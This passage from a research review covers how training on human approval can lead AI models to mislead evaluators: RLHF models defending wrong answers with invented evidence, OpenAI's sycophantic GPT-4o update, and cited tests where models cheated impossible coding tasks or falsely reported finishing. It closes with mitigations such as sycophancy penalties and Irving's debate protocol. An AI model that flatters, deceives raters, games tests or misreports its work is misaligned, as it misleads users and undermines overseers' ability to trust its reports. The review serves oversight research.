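Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The last column uses only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the increase. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before.

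On the questions, people went from rejecting most wrong answers to approving about two thirds of them. Because this average error rate is above one half, there must have been some wrong answers that people were more likely to approve than reject. With the first reward model, people's overall accuracy fell below that of a coin toss.

The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator accepted only the trained model's program.

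Later work has cast serious doubt on whether ordinary RLHF caused these changes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training process had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models never received the passages. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

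Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could fit them, and let it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but went back to shortened passages for the language model and none for the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original researchers told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic setup, since human raters often can't check everything either, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

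Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how persuasive the remaining wrong answers were. But even if people approved 70% of them, approved wrong answers would make up only 20% of all answers at 72% accuracy, compared with 35% at 50% accuracy. The programming result is less affected. Cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions and limiting program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues ran only small exploratory checks on this task.

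The human measurements remain good evidence of what optimisation does when the reward depends on persuasiveness and hardly at all on truth, but poor evidence of how often standard training creates that situation. Wen and colleagues had a similar result of their own. When they used true correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

### More time to check

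People who judge an answer in three minutes might do better with more time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers about 20 minutes to research each question online. Each participant answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated their confidence in each option, read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question without AI tools and gave a final verdict. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

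Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference was not significant. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have given an accuracy of 75%.

Research helped participants distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when it was wrong. But on average, it still rose. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

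Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model beat both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy improves scores while people still know things the model doesn't, but people using it cannot catch the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

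Nobody had optimised GPT-4's answers against these participants, so the experiment does not measure the effect of optimisation. But it suggests that a rater who has already seen the system's answer may return to the case with more time and become more certain of the same error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a released product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.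 The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update did well on automated tests before release, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

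The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as the new reward, so behaviour that the reward had encouraged was likely to do well in the trial. In world C, fresh labels from the same raters appeared to confirm the mistaken rule for the same reason. The expert testers used a different standard, and their doubts were more informative than the larger set of ratings.

OpenAI noticed the problem and acted on it within a few days. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28. It monitored user feedback, among other signals, during those days, so users' reactions could reveal the problem as well as contribute to it. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

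The episode is limited evidence about optimisation because OpenAI changed several things at once, gives no measurements of sycophancy, and describes its explanation as an early assessment. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has misled people in practice, but consider this importantly different from using paid annotators. A user who asks whether their personal plan is brilliant has more reason to reward a "yes" than a paid annotator does.

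### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once somebody looks for it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute on safety research by AI agents, considers mistakes that even experts may not recognise. This research includes judgments that have no clear criteria for success and that human reviewers get systematically wrong. Training on the reviewers' approval would remove the mistakes they notice and leave, or even encourage, those they don't.

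Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious mistakes, each of which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers catch 87.5% of all the mistakes. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 4.5 obvious and 8 subtle mistakes remain. The work is much better, but reviewers now catch only 47% of the remaining mistakes. A developer who relied on the original 87.5% would expect reviewers to miss one or two of these mistakes, but they would miss between six and seven.

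In this mild version of the argument, the number of subtle mistakes still falls slightly. If subtle mistakes also make the work look more impressive, training could increase them, as in the best-of-N example. The paper adds that reviewers might miss them because AI systems may make mistakes unlike those people are used to finding, and because the systems can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

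In most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. The paper argues that safety research cannot rely on this, because the first clear sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous system. This argument is a forecast, and the paper includes no experiment on reviewers, but it cites developers' tests in which current models cheated or misreported their work. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

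### Limiting the optimisation

Weaker optimisation makes a system less likely to find answers that raters overrate, and it may sacrifice little quality. In the example with 1% bad answers, choosing from 10 candidates instead of 100 cuts the chance of a bad one from 63% to 10%. If raters rank the good answers correctly, the best of 10 good answers is on average at the 91st percentile for quality, and the best of 100 is at the 99th. Going from 10 candidates to 100 in this example therefore adds most of the risk but little of the benefit. The right stopping point depends on how common the overrated answers are, which the ratings do not show.

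A developer who knows what raters overrate can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would produce. In the earlier calculation, where bad answers received a reward that was too high by g, a penalty of g would keep their share at 1%.

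This penalty suits sycophancy because people can usually tell whether a response agrees with the user, even when they don't know whether the user is right. Developers cannot write a similar penalty for a flaw nobody has identified.

### Debate with an allowance for unknown errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. This is the assumption of adversarial noise, applied to questions. He therefore proposes a version of debate in which the opposing system may overrule people's answers on up to that fraction of questions.

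The opponent first chooses a rule that marks certain questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent can replace the human answer with any other, so a winning argument must still win under every permitted set of replacements.

Suppose the distribution consists of 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so the opponent can replace ten answers. An argument that depends on a single answer fails, but one that depends on a majority of 21 separate answers succeeds if all 21 originally support it, because at least 11 still do. Allowing these replacements protects against any ten mistakes, but it also makes the debate reject true claims that lack this much independent support.

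A rule covering every possible question would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking it whether to replace a given answer. Resetting Cliff after each question keeps its choices consistent, and the developer can sample questions to check that it doesn't mark too many for replacement. But Cliff may have to plan much of the debate in advance. With debaters of limited ability, the protocol may also protect only against sets of errors simple enough to describe efficiently.

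The example also shows why Irving warns that a low error rate on natural questions does not guarantee safety. People could be right on 990 of the 1,000 ordinary questions while the debates kept returning to the other ten. The developer may not know the natural distribution but can observe the induced one by running the trained debaters. However, the developer would still have to assume how accurate people are on the induced questions, and further training could change those questions.

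In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objects that experiments can't establish ε for the many questions without known true answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which the developer could compare with the original raters' answers. If such a team rechecked 300 randomly chosen questions and found no mistakes, the developer could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. This works only if the team doesn't share the original raters' blind spots and the developer can sample from the right distribution, which Irving admits is hard.

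Irving's other suggestion is to increase ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then reduce it slightly. He concedes this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error allowance that still lets the system make progress, which may be smaller than the number of mistakes people make.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues for a more detailed theory of human error. For example, tired raters make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated raters make mistakes in a predictable direction. A single ε doesn't distinguish between these, although using more raters could remove many of the random mistakes.

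Experiments give some support to simple forms of debate. In the preliminary study by Recchia and colleagues, people who consulted GPT-3.5 got 69% of difficult questions right, significantly fewer than the 75% the model got right alone. People who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73% right, not significantly different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. They know of no published test in which human judges using any such protocol did better than judges advised by a leading model that chose which answer to defend. None of these experiments tested Irving's allowance for errors.
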